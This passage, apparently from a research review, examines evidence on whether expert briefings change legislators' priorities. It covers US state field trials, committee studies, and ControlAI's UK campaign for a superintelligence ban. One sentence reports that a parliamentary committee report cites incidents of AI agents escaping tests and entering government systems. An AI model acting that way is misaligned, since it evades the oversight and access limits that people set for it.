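### Support for a bill

Stronger evidence requires a trial that measures something legislators do in public. Adam Zelizer, then a doctoral student, got permission from the leaders of an unnamed Southern state legislature to work as an unpaid intern for its Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group with no formal power over bills. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) reports three trials there.

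The first, in 2015, covered 76 of the 99 members of the lower house and 16 bills to help veterans. For each legislator, Zelizer drew four of the 16 bills at random and explained them in a private meeting of about 15 minutes, with a one-page report on each. One bill concerned a state scholarship that stopped paying after a set number of course credits. Students training as military officers had to take extra courses, so they lost the scholarship up to a year early. The report described the rule, the proposed exemption and its cost, at least $200,000 a year. It listed the bill's sponsors but not the other politicians or groups that supported it.

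All 76 legislators accepted a meeting, and Zelizer briefed 74 of them in person. Each legislator heard about four bills and not about the other twelve, so Zelizer could compare how the same person treated both groups. Legislators cosponsored 8.1% of the bills they had not heard about and 13.5% of those they had. That is an increase of 5.4 percentage points, or about two thirds, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 points.

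Legislators cosponsored bills 41 times after 304 bill briefings. Without the briefings, they would probably have done so about 25 times. That is one extra cosponsor for every 19 briefings, or roughly one for every five meetings. This is a good use of an intern's time, though legislators who cosponsor a bill may still be far from writing one themselves.

Two of Zelizer's findings suggest that the meetings informed legislators rather than just reminding them that the bills existed. First, the effects were nearly the same for bills that later reached the floor, which everyone presumably noticed, as for bills that did not (5.8 and 5.2 points). Second, and more directly, Zelizer's briefing on one badly drafted bill pointed out the flaw, and briefed legislators were about 16 points less likely than others to cosponsor the bill and 17 points less likely to vote for it. A mere reminder should not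 have reduced support. But Zelizer singled out this one bill afterwards, and only the difference in votes was statistically significant.

In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018), briefings worked mainly on legislators who often cosponsored the sponsor's other bills. Among legislators with an average record of supporting the sponsor, 10.7% cosponsored a bill after a briefing and 5.1% without one. Among those who rarely supported the sponsor, the briefing made almost no difference. This pattern was clear when Zelizer measured past support in the same session but not when he used the previous session, so it is less secure than the main result. Zelizer concludes from this pattern that better information can polarise a legislature by helping members act on leanings they already had.

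The setting was unusually favourable. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, and the legislature had abolished its joint committee on veterans' affairs a few years earlier, so members had few other sources of information. Hardly anyone opposes helping veterans. Zelizer picked bipartisan subjects to avoid influencing contested policy. That was responsible, but if other researchers do the same, the evidence will remain thinnest on the issues that divide legislators most.

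A bill to make sellers of synthetic DNA check their orders would be fairly similar, because it is technical and few voters have heard of it. The Senate's AI talks of September 2026 were different because party leaders, companies and the president had all taken positions, and a one-page report would have had to compete with those.

### Who delivers the information

The second trial, in 2016, tested whether it matters who delivers the information. It covered 81 legislators and 16 bills on veterans. 29 legislators were assigned to meet a caucus staffer, 24 to meet a disabled veteran who campaigned on these issues, and the other 28 to meet neither. The staffer and the veteran gave the same information in person, and each met most of their assigned legislators.

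Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, report this trial with three others from a Northern state. They conclude that policy information can influence legislators, but that legislators are cautious when it comes from a lobbyist. The staffer's meetings raised support by more than 10 points before adjustment, while the campaigner's did not raise it.

The contrast between the staffer and the campaigner is weaker than it looks because, by chance, the staffer's list contained more than its share of two bills that were already popular. Zelizer (2018) adjusts for this in the supplementary materials to *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* and estimates an effect of 4.4 points for the staffer and 0.7 for the campaigner. Each estimate has a standard error of more than 3.5 points, so the 2016 trial alone cannot show that the staffer did better. The 2015 trial is stronger evidence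 that the staffer had an effect, but it did not include a campaigner for comparison.

The other three trials concerned state money for colleges. In two of them, run in 2016 and 2017, a lobbyist for a private college sent randomly selected state legislators a one-page report on one of two budget items, student aid or building grants. Each of these trials covered just over 200 legislators, and the lobbyist asked all of them to tweet in support. In the last trial, the head of a trade association emailed half of 196 legislators about student aid and did not contact the rest.

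The reports made no detectable difference. In the first two of these trials, legislators were slightly less likely to endorse an item when they had received the report on it. In the third, nobody in either group tweeted. A second year of lobbying did not appear to help either. Legislators with no report in either year supported an item 2.4% of the time, those with a report in one year 3.2%, and those with reports in both years 1.2%.

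With support this rare, the trials could have missed a useful effect. If reports raised tweeting by 60%, as Zelizer's briefings raised cosponsorship, the rate would rise from 2.4% to about 3.8%, or three extra tweets among 200 legislators. Camp and colleagues designed the trials to detect an effect of around 12 percentage points, the size Grose and colleagues had found earlier when lobbyists talked to legislative staff over dinner. The same pitch had not worked in the capitol building, so the meal or the longer conversation may have mattered more than the facts. The lobbyists in the college trials used email and post instead.

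Camp and colleagues also point out that these bills and budget items were largely finished. Lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when an office is deciding what to work on or how to draft it. Attention to a neglected risk depends mostly on that earlier stage, which none of the four trials tested.

Colleagues may be better messengers than staff or lobbyists. In the third trial in the Southern legislature, a bipartisan caucus of 16 first-term members put forward 45 bills. Zelizer randomly selected one bill per member for its sponsor to present at a caucus meeting. Seven members never came, leaving nine bills selected for discussion and 16 for comparison. Discussion raised cosponsorship and votes, and the biggest gains were among members of the other party.

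Zelizer's explanation is that legislators hear little about the other party's bills and hesitate to support what they don't understand. Nine bills are too few to put much weight on, and several sponsors mixed facts with personal appeals. One, who wanted first responders to carry an opioid antidote, told the meeting that a brother-in-law had died of an overdose. Still, the result is encouraging for the new House AI caucus, which is also bipartisan.

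### From one member to others

Most legislators in the Southern legislature shared an office suite with one or two colleagues. Their assistants talked all day in a common room, where Zelizer also had a desk, and he suspected that news of briefings spread there. He could test this because legislators were drawn at random for briefings. If a legislator had not been briefed on a bill but an officemate had, any extra support for the bill probably came from the officemate.

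Zelizer combined the 2015 and 2016 trials, which gave 2,080 pairs of legislators and bills. A direct briefing raised cosponsorship by 4.5 percentage points, and a briefing for an officemate raised it by 3.5. When a legislator and an officemate were both due for briefings, the increase was 11.8 points, more than the two effects combined. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), Zelizer gave a lower estimate for the officemate effect, about 60% of the direct effect.

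The spillover appeared only on bills that reached the floor, where it was 8.6 points, compared with 0.3 for bills that died in committee. Legislators seem to ask each other for advice when they need to take a position. In *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow*, Zelizer (2019) takes this as a reason to see a legislature as a group whose members depend on each other. But most neglected issues never reach the floor, and if nobody has to vote on a pandemic bill, few members will ask the colleague who understands it.

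Members also chose their officemates, who were always from the same party and tended to be friends from neighbouring districts. The randomly assigned briefings show that officemates influenced each other, but strangers sharing an office might not do so in the same way.

Fong ran a similar test without a trial in *Expertise, Networks, and Interpersonal Influence in Congress*. The study looked at what happens when a member of Congress learns about a new subject by joining a committee. Most members join committees just after an election, when much else is changing, so Fong used the 289 seats that members took up mid-session between 1979 and 2015, usually because someone had died, resigned or moved to another committee.

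Fong expected new committee members to influence colleagues who already trusted them, and used past cosponsorship to identify those colleagues. A colleague from the same party counted as connected if they had cosponsored at least ten of the new committee member's bills over three Congresses, and a colleague from the other party if they had cosponsored at least five. Fong then compared how often each new committee member and connected colleague voted together on the committee's bills in the Congress before the appointment and the Congress after it. To account for other changes, such as growing conflict between the parties, Fong matched each pair with a similar pair in which neither member had joined the committee.

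After the appointment, connected colleagues voted with the new committee member 2.9 percentage points more often, up from 73.5%. That amounts to about four votes per colleague over a two-year Congress. About 3.3% of possible pairs were connected, so the average member of a 435-seat House would have about 14 connected colleagues. One newly informed member might therefore change more than 50 individual votes, but these would be spread over many bills and few would affect the outcome.

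The effect was 4.5 points between members of different parties and 1.4 between members of the same party, though the second figure could be due to chance. Colleagues from a member's own party usually vote with their party, so their advice adds little, while an expert from the other party is more likely to supply a reason to vote differently.

Fong also estimates that such advice accounts for 18% of all votes in Congress, with a range from 5% to 32%. This is the shakiest part of the study, because Fong multiplies the four changed votes by every trusted colleague on every committee, which assumes that no two of them ever changed the same vote. The main result has a different weakness. A committee seat brings power as well as knowledge, so a colleague might vote with the new member in the hope of a favour from the committee. Fong's trusted colleagues had supported the member before the appointment,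 which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

These studies suggest briefing members whose bills attract cosponsors from both parties, because they could pass information on to colleagues who would never open an expert's email. However, a briefing gives members much less exposure to a subject than two years of committee hearings, and Fong and Zelizer each measured whether members supported bills that others had presented to them. Neither study shows that a legislator who takes a colleague's advice on a vote becomes interested in the subject.

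### A lasting priority

Two other trials measured outcomes besides clicks and cosponsorships. Max Crowley and colleagues at Penn State matched a random selection of congressional offices with researchers on child and family policy, who answered questions and met staff. The matched offices later introduced about 23% more bills that used the language of research than unmatched offices did.

Bills take real work, so this is the best experimental evidence that continuing contact with experts affects what congressional offices produce. But the offices may not have worked more on children, since an office already planning a foster care bill could have added a sentence about evidence to it. If the same model worked for biosecurity, it might improve the bills of members who already write biosecurity bills without leading more members to write them.

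The economist Jonas Hjort and co-authors ran the other trial, with mayors in Brazil. They invited a random group to sessions about research showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. More than a year later, the towns of the invited mayors were 10 percentage points more likely to be sending such letters. This policy was easier to adopt than a law to prevent a catastrophe, which needs a majority and costs money. Mayors are executives and can order a letter without winning a vote, and the letters were cheap and brought in money.

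| Trial | Who received the information | What researchers measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff, 2021 | State legislative offices | Clicks, webinar sign-ups and attendance | Up 28% (expert information), 34% (stories) |
| Penn State, substance use | State and federal policymakers | Opens, clicks and replies | Up with the sender's own story, flat or down with someone else's |
| Zelizer, 2015 | 76 state legislators | Cosponsorship | Up about 5 points |
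| Camp and colleagues, four trials | State legislators | Cosponsorship, tweets | None found from lobbyists |
| Crowley and colleagues | Congressional offices | Research language in bills | About 23% more such bills |
| Hjort and co-authors | Brazilian mayors | Adoption of a policy | Up 10 points |

No trial in the table measured whether an issue took up a larger share of a legislator's work several years later. The nearest is the Brazilian trial, which tracked a single decision by executives rather than legislators. Groups have briefed UK lawmakers on catastrophic risks, but they did not randomly select which lawmakers to brief.

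The gap exists partly because Congress has too few members for a reliable trial. Suppose 2% of legislators would become champions of biosecurity without briefings, and a good series of briefings doubled this to 4%. If researchers briefed half of Congress, they would expect about 11 champions in that half and 5 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect, they would need more than 1,100 legislators in each group, which is about twice the membership of Congress. State legislatures are therefore the only realistic place in the United States for such a trial.

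If briefed members pass on what they learn to members of the comparison group, the trial will understate the effect. Researchers could avoid most of this spillover by briefing some whole legislatures and not others, but then they would have only 50 legislatures to compare.

A cheaper test may already be possible. In 2021, Schiff and Schiff emailed thousands of legislators messages that were assigned at random, and state bills are public. Anyone with the list of assignments could count the AI bills each legislator has sponsored since then. Finding no difference would prove little, because a single email is a weak intervention. But if the legislators who received expert information had sponsored even slightly more AI bills five years later, it would be the first experimental sign that information can create a lasting interest.

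## Which lawmakers are open to experts, and how does advice reach them?

Outside field experiments, lawmakers choose whether to hear from experts, by accepting a meeting, hiring a specialist or deleting an email. Openness to expert advice means being willing both to seek out expert evidence and to change priorities because of it, and a lawmaker can easily seek out evidence without changing priorities.

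Lists of meetings show which lawmakers sought advice or agreed to hear it, but some take meetings out of politeness, and others want support for a view they already hold. Better evidence of openness would be a lawmaker who gave a risk more time after hearing from experts, or less time because the experts thought it exaggerated. In Zelizer's first trial, legislators showed this kind of openness when they became less likely to support a badly drafted bill after learning about its flaw. Outside such trials, researchers rarely know what a lawmaker would have done without the advice.

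### Evidence in speeches

Lawmakers' speeches are easier to study than their changes of mind. In *Epistemic orientation predicts legislative effectiveness among members of the US Congress*, Aroyehun, Lewandowsky and Garcia (2026) scored floor speeches from 1873 to 2024 and Twitter posts from 2013 to 2022. They cut long speeches into passages of roughly a hundred words. Three language models rated each passage on two scales, one for evidence-based language and one for intuition-based language. A second method measured how close the passage was in meaning to 15 terms for each kind of language. Averaging the two methods gave an "evidence minus intuition" score.

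In both parties, members further from the political centre used less evidence-based language. Members who used more of it in floor speeches also tended to use more of it on Twitter (a correlation of 0.44), so the measure seems to reflect a fairly stable trait. Members who used more evidence-based language also tended to be more effective lawmakers by Volden and Wiseman's score, even after Aroyehun and colleagues accounted for party, seniority, committee posts, subject and how much each member spoke. The link is weak, with a raw correlation of 0.14, so differences in language account for about 2% of the differences in effectiveness.

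The results can't show that citing evidence makes members more effective. A member whose bill reaches the floor has to explain what it does and what it costs, and that alone would raise the member's score for citing evidence.

The score also does not measure openness. A senator who has opposed arms control for thirty years and defends that position with missile counts would score high, while a colleague who told the Senate that a scientist's warning had kept them awake and changed their mind might score low. The score depends on how a passage is worded, not on whether its facts are right. A researcher could measure openness better by looking for members who cite evidence against their own earlier votes.

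### Overworked offices and alarming words

Some lawmakers who would listen to an expert never find the time. In late 2019 and 2020, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy for *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*. The interviewees, found through trusted contacts, were officials, advisers and staff of companies and non-governmental organisations. None was a legislator, so the interviews give only other people's views of lawmakers.

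One interviewee, who had left a government research job for an NGO, compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs" who can think only about the next thing. In the illustrative rule, this time pressure is a high C (cost). If the interviewee is right, some neglect of catastrophic risks is nearly accidental, and experts could reduce it by saving offices time, without changing anyone's values.

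Wording was another obstacle. One interviewee thought that talk of "global catastrophic risk" scares senior leaders and sounds "too far out", and suggested "tail end risk mitigation", which is closer to the terms officials already use. Less alarming wording may get an expert a hearing, but it can also hide how large the danger is. Another interviewee, who worked on health security, said that treasury officials will ask what "preparedness" means and what return it brings, and that budget officials have no standard definition of it.

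Advice can also work when the lawmaker isn't open to it. An interviewee whose job was to influence legislators said they had persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress that one catastrophic risk deserved more attention. The interviewee then helped the aide change a few words in a directive, which moved a significant amount of money to research on the ethics of the subject. The interviewee said the member "doesn't really actually care or understand these issues".

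The interviewee is the only source for this story, and people who influence legislators for a living have reason to remember their successes. But if such cases are common, researchers who count a member's bills and directives are partly measuring the staff's interests. Attention driven by an aide may also end when the aide changes jobs.

### ControlAI's briefings in the UK

The largest body of direct evidence on how lawmakers respond to advice about AI risk comes from a campaign by ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. In late 2024 it began offering UK parliamentarians briefings on the risk of human extinction from AI and asking those who attended to sign a public statement.

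García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes how a policy adviser briefed more than 70 UK lawmakers over about six months. Just over a third were MPs, a similar share were members of the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Between 80% and 85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot for simple tasks. MPs typically had three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some peers had none. Many lawmakers found a 45-minute briefing valuable because nobody in their office had time to do the research. This matches what Nathan and Hyams heard about overwork, though both accounts come from people who wanted lawmakers' time.

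García Martínez treats kind words after a meeting as weak evidence, because parliamentarians are polite and won't tell a visitor that the meeting wasted their time. A signature, an introduction to a colleague or an offer to sponsor an event counts for more. By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers briefed had signed.

Lawmakers signed the campaign's statement, although people had warned at the start that none would sign one worded so strongly. The wording is more careful than it looks. A lawmaker who privately thinks extinction very unlikely could still sign, because the only one of the three short paragraphs that mentions extinction just reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk a global priority. In the other two, the signatories warn that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and ask the government to keep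 its promise to regulate the most powerful systems.

By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, 93 of them at Westminster, according to an assessment that lgonza and a co-author posted online. About 48.5% of the lawmakers who had not supported the campaign before a meeting signed after it. The campaign had about three full-time staff working on Parliament.

After more than 140 briefings, ControlAI's adviser had come to think that party made little difference to how a meeting went. It seemed to matter more whether the lawmaker had a background in computing, had worked on other problems that need many countries or people to cooperate, such as climate change, or had a child who worked in technology. This is an impression from conversations with lawmakers who agreed to talk, rather than a count of who signed. A researcher could test it by comparing the degrees and past environmental work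 of the signatories, whose names are public, with those of colleagues from the same party who did not sign.

### Counting those who never came

The success rate of nearly one in two leaves out lawmakers who declined a meeting or didn't reply, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds that lawmakers are open to experts on AI risk. A stricter rate would use all UK lawmakers as its base, since ControlAI approached all of them, according to Andrea (2026), who works there.

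The assessment by lgonza puts the signatories at about 8.9% of all parliamentarians. That percentage implies a total of about 1,400, roughly the Commons and the Lords combined, but 32 of the signatories sit in the other three legislatures. Including those legislatures' 279 seats lowers the share to about 7%.

| Legislature | Signatories, May 2026 | Members | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons | 46–47 | 650 | 7% |
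| House of Lords | 46–47 | about 750 | 6% |
| Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland | 32 | 279 | 11% |
| All | 125 | about 1,680 | 7% |

Some of these lawmakers signed without a meeting. The campaign had held just over 160 meetings. If each was with a different lawmaker who had not yet signed, a 48.5% signing rate would mean about 78 signatures, or slightly under 5% of all UK lawmakers.

The lower figure probably understates openness, because many of the people who didn't reply won't have read the invitation. The higher figure overstates it, because a lawmaker who agrees to hear about extinction for 45 minutes is more likely than most to take the idea seriously. The adviser also started by looking for parliamentarians interested in AI, and turned to the rest because that approach was slow.

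Neither figure measures the effect of a briefing, because there was no comparison group. By the same arithmetic, about 47 lawmakers signed by email, before their meeting began, or in some other way. Some of those who signed after a briefing might also have signed if someone had just sent them the text.

The rise in the signing rate from one in three to nearly one in two is just as hard to interpret. For the overall rate to reach 48.5%, about 60% of the lawmakers in the later meetings must have signed, unless some from the early meetings signed after a delay. The briefers may have improved, but AI was also in the news more, and each new signatory could see a longer list of colleagues who had already signed.

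ControlAI could have measured the effect of its invitations with little extra effort by randomly choosing half of the lawmakers to approach in the first year. With more than 800 in each half, chance could not plausibly have explained a difference between signing rates of, say, 7% and 1%. The campaign could also have compared the two groups' speeches and written questions.

Nearly all the figures come from ControlAI's campaign and people close to it. Members of Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, wrote the assessment and let ControlAI comment on the draft. They disclose this and invite criticism. Outsiders can check the list of signatories, but not the number of meetings or refusals.

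The assessment tries to fill the gap by comparing ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, gained support much more slowly, winning over 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, nearly twice as many as ControlAI had after sixteen months. ControlAI's pace is impressive given that it started with no contacts and an unfamiliar subject, but a fast pace can't replace a comparison group.

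Signing a statement also takes little effort, though putting one's name near the word "extinction" may bring some ridicule. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, signed the 2023 statement on extinction that ControlAI's briefers show to lawmakers. Six months later, he told a reporter that he wasn't sure AI posed a threat on that scale, according to *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a Politico article from late 2023. He has kept working on AI since then, so his signature did go with real attention to the issue, but it was a poor guide to how certain he was.

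Signatories can also want different things. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who helps lead the campaign, warned of an existential risk in an interview with Ahmed (2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). But she also complained that Britain depended on American and Chinese models, and said success would include serious investment in British AI.

### From signatures to a bill

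Lawmakers' next steps are better evidence of openness because they took more effort. Not all of these steps began with ControlAI. According to Westminster Brief, an MP who opened a Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025 thanked two people from another campaign group, PauseAI, for help in preparing for it. The MP also urged colleagues to read PauseAI's briefing.

ControlAI credits its own work with two debates in the Lords. In a debate on 8 January 2026, transcribed by Parallel Parliament (2026), one peer asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban, all of which ControlAI also wants. But the peer described a lifelong interest in the subject that began with a book called *The Silicon Idol*, and had first spoken about it as a hereditary peer in their twenties. A briefing therefore cannot have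 created that interest, though it may have given the peer an opportunity to express it.

In another debate three weeks later, a speaker recalled that Baroness Warnock's committee had proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos long before scientists could keep one alive that long (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The example gave peers a reason to set rules for a technology that did not yet exist, without requiring them to judge a technical argument about AI.

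Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, is the clearest case of growing involvement. In December 2025 he wrote in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* that he had recently signed an open letter calling for an international ban on superintelligence. In March 2026 he tabled an amendment to a cyber security bill, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties cosponsored it. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* notes that the amendment could provide the first legal definition of superintelligence.

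On 8 September he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, using a procedure that lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. ControlAI had written the bill, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports. Its full draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, existed by May. The bill would create criminal offences, restrict the steps that lead towards superintelligence and require the government to seek a global ban.

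Sobel had spoken for Labour on the environment in opposition, which fits the adviser's impression that people who have worked on other shared problems are more receptive. His case also fits Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying as a subsidy, because ControlAI had already drafted the bill. Its new offences and monitoring powers would have taken an MP's small office months to draft. In the illustrative rule, Sobel's C was therefore close to the effort of making the case for the bill. This makes the bill weaker evidence of his conviction than one he had written himself, but it is hard to explain why he spent a year on articles, an amendment and a speech if he had no conviction.

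Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the ban, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. If they all came from the 93 Westminster signatories of May, about three in four of that group had moved from asking for regulation to asking for a ban. Far fewer took the more demanding steps. Of the 46 or so MPs who had signed the original statement, at most 12, including Sobel, signed the amendment, and only Sobel introduced a bill.

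Bills of this kind seldom become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support. The government refused to support this one but was "exploring" narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The bill's next Commons debate was scheduled for 13 November.

Attention rose elsewhere in Parliament that month for reasons that may have little to do with the campaign. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of any power to halt a dangerous model. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), cites recent incidents in which AI agents escaped from tests and entered government systems. The committee heard from its own witnesses, so its members had access to experts whether or not they had met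 ControlAI.

On 30 November Burnham called for countries to "draw a line in the sand" and keep humans in control of AI. He promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, much as the September letter had asked. But in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he links his warning to conversations over the previous few days with the heads of AI companies and the government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models. ControlAI's influence can't be ruled out, since it had briefed the prime minister's office at some point before May.

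### Staff and fellows

ControlAI's British meetings were mostly with lawmakers. More than 70 parliamentarians attended García Martínez's meetings, and only eight meetings in that period were with staff alone. In the United States, ControlAI met staff at more than 90 congressional offices but only 18 members of Congress in about nine months. A US senator may employ dozens of people, and an expert usually has to persuade one of them before meeting the senator, and may never get that meeting.

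Groups that work on biosecurity use the same route. Sam Nunn's Nuclear Threat Initiative says it helped host a briefing for congressional staff on preventing biological catastrophe. A former congressman opened the event, and a White House biodefence official and a university specialist discussed topics including a legal requirement to screen orders for synthetic DNA. An aide who attends can bring the idea to a member who would never have made time to attend.

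A fellowship places a specialist in a lawmaker's office as an extra member of staff, usually for about a year, and an outside organisation pays the salary. The fellow answers questions as they come up, reads drafts and can write a bill. This is much closer to Robert Kadlec's role on Richard Burr's staff than to a single briefing, although Burr's subcommittee employed Kadlec directly.

In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a funder backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, funded more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, according to Fortune (2023). The Horizon Institute, which placed many such fellows, started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and received $11.8 million in 2023 from another of the couple's organisations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in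 key government offices, secured influence*. Technology companies also funded a smaller group of AI fellows in Congress.

Offices choose whether to host a fellow, so those with one probably cared more about AI already. A fairer comparison would include only offices that asked for an AI fellow, and test whether those that got one did more on AI risk than those that didn't. A fellow could still have a large effect, because an office with some interest but no expertise is the kind that falls just short under the illustrative rule, and a free specialist lowers C even if the member cares no more than before.

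### Science offices

A legislature can also employ its own experts. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1974 to 1995, when the new Republican majority under Speaker Newt Gingrich stopped funding it. The office studied subjects from acid rain to the accuracy of lie detectors, as Moran (2026) recounts in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, an opinion article that argues for rebuilding it.

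The office also worked on catastrophic risks. In 1979 it described the effects of nuclear war for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. In 1993 it estimated that an aircraft spreading 100 kilograms of anthrax spores over Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people, depending on the weather. Any member of Congress could have read that estimate in the eight years before the anthrax letters, but most did not take up biosecurity until the letters contaminated their colleagues' offices.

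On 29 October 2026 five representatives introduced a bill to create a successor. Three of them, Don Beyer, Bill Foster and Jay Obernolte, are among the members with the most technical training. Another, Sean Casten of Illinois, said that he could judge energy technologies but could not claim the same expertise in cybersecurity or gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population (Office of Representative Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026). Lawmakers with some technical knowledge may be more aware of what they don't know, and they may also be the ones who would enjoy the new office's reports.

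In the meantime, Congress can still get advice from the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. But a successor would spread the cost of research across all 535 members, which could help those like the senior Democrat who thought it would be a waste for one office to study AI at length.

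Britain's Parliament has had a Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology since 1989. Its best-known publications are briefings of about four pages. Doctoral students on short fellowships write many of them, and outside specialists review them before publication. MPs and peers sit on the office's board with scientists. The office serves both chambers and doesn't ask anyone to sign anything, so lawmakers have less reason to suspect its motives. That also makes it less likely to pursue an MP who has never thought about pandemics. By contrast, ControlAI's adviser sent repeated reminders, and some lawmakers were grateful for them.

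### Repetition and money

Critics of the funded fellows argue that lawmakers who listen to the fellows are not hearing the full range of expert opinion. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, an anonymous AI and biosecurity researcher blames Washington's interest in extinction on a message so "constantly in your face" that people assumed the danger was real without questioning it. The article reports that all three Senate offices Chuck Schumer had chosen to help him study AI had staff funded by Open Philanthropy.

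Other critics thought the focus on catastrophe drew attention away from biased facial recognition and threats to privacy, or would lead to rules that protected the largest AI companies from competitors. Lieu wondered why so few of the groups that lobbied him about extinction asked him to regulate facial recognition. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher, claimed that a centre where she had worked pressed its staff to describe problems as catastrophic to win grants. The centre replied that its work on large biological threats began long before its first grant from Open Philanthropy.

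Alexander Berger, who runs Open Philanthropy, answered that people had also called its work on pandemics speculative until Covid-19. He argued that data on catastrophes that have not happened will always be scarce, and that this is no reason to dismiss them. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands past cases before taking a risk seriously, but it doesn't address the complaint about repetition. Covid-19 shows only that one neglected warning was right, and funders can repeat a mistaken warning just as often. Berger also acknowledged real disagreement among experts, but a lawmaker with a single funded specialist in the office may not hear much about it.

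ControlAI's supporters reply that industry does far more lobbying. lgonza found at least 530 meetings between UK ministers and companies or other groups promoting AI from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. In the United States, according to a figure Moran cites, the six largest technology companies employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, or about 360 in total.

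These comparisons overstate the gap in advice about AI risk. ControlAI mostly meets backbenchers and peers, whose meetings don't appear in the records of ministers' meetings, and technology companies' lobbyists also work on tax, competition and privacy. ControlAI has wealthy backers too, including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. Industry also shares some of ControlAI's concerns. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Burnham's warning followed calls with two of the three.

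Even so, repetition alone is a poor explanation, because industry lobbies so heavily. If lawmakers adopted whatever they heard most often, they would mainly have adopted the companies' case for AI's benefits. Several MPs and staff who met García Martínez said they often heard that case and were glad to hear about the risks for once.

Researchers can help separate a lawmaker's interest in AI risk from a funded specialist's by checking what the office does after the specialist's fellowship ends. If the office stops working on AI risk, the interest was probably the fellow's. The three senators Schumer chose all had funded staff in 2023, and none was leading a main bill on AI risk in late 2026. Three offices are too few to settle the question, but records of where fellows worked and when they left would allow the same check on many more.

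## Does a committee seat create interest or follow from it?

A member who joins a committee can draw on specialist help for as long as they keep the seat, whereas a fellow usually leaves a lawmaker's office after about a year. Committee staff research policy, draft bills, sift what interest groups send in and investigate government agencies, according to Mills and Selin (2017). Committees can also borrow staff from those agencies, so a senator may get help from a biodefence official without hiring one.

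Members also question witnesses at hearings, and the chair largely decides which hearings to hold and which bills to take up. Outsiders have a reason to contact committee members. Powell (2014), in *Money in Exile*, studied members who lost a committee seat because their party had lost many House seats, and found that the industries the committee regulated then gave them less money. Scientists who want to influence a bill probably also contact the members who can change it.

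A seat can also make colleagues listen to a legislator. For *Knowledge, Expertise, and Committee Power in the Contemporary Congress*, Curry interviewed congressional staff and studied every amendment offered on the House floor from 2005 to 2008. Curry found that committees could influence other members through specialised knowledge even when party leaders bypassed the traditional procedures.

In the illustrative rule, a seat therefore lowers C (cost) and raises S (standing). But many members choose committees that suit interests they already have. *Style and substance in the U.S. House of Representatives*, by Sulkin and Bernhard, sorts the activity of 1,049 representatives between 1989 and 2008 into five styles. The most common, at 31% of observations, was the "policy specialist", whose bills mostly fall within their committees' subjects. These members may have taken up a subject after getting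 the seat, or sought the seat because the subject already interested them.

### Members who got seats they had not requested

New House members tell their party which committees they want. A party steering committee then nominates them, the full party approves the nominations and the House formally elects them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Rules Governing House Committee and Subcommittee Assignment Procedures* (2025) explains. Many don't get what they asked for, so researchers can separate the effect of holding a seat from the effect of wanting one.

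In *Committee membership makes Representatives better lawmakers, benefitting Congress as a whole*, Miler followed four cohorts of new members over their first four terms between 1987 and 2000. Miler compared the members' committee requests, taken from other scholars' archival research, with their official assignments and found that party leaders had put a third of them on committees they had not requested. Miler then counted the bills each member sponsored in the committee's field, allowing for majority status and previous work in that field.

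Over their first four terms combined, committee members who had not asked for their seats sponsored, on average, about as many bills on the committee's subject as those who had. Both groups sponsored about twice as many as legislators who had shown an interest in the subject but did not sit on the committee.

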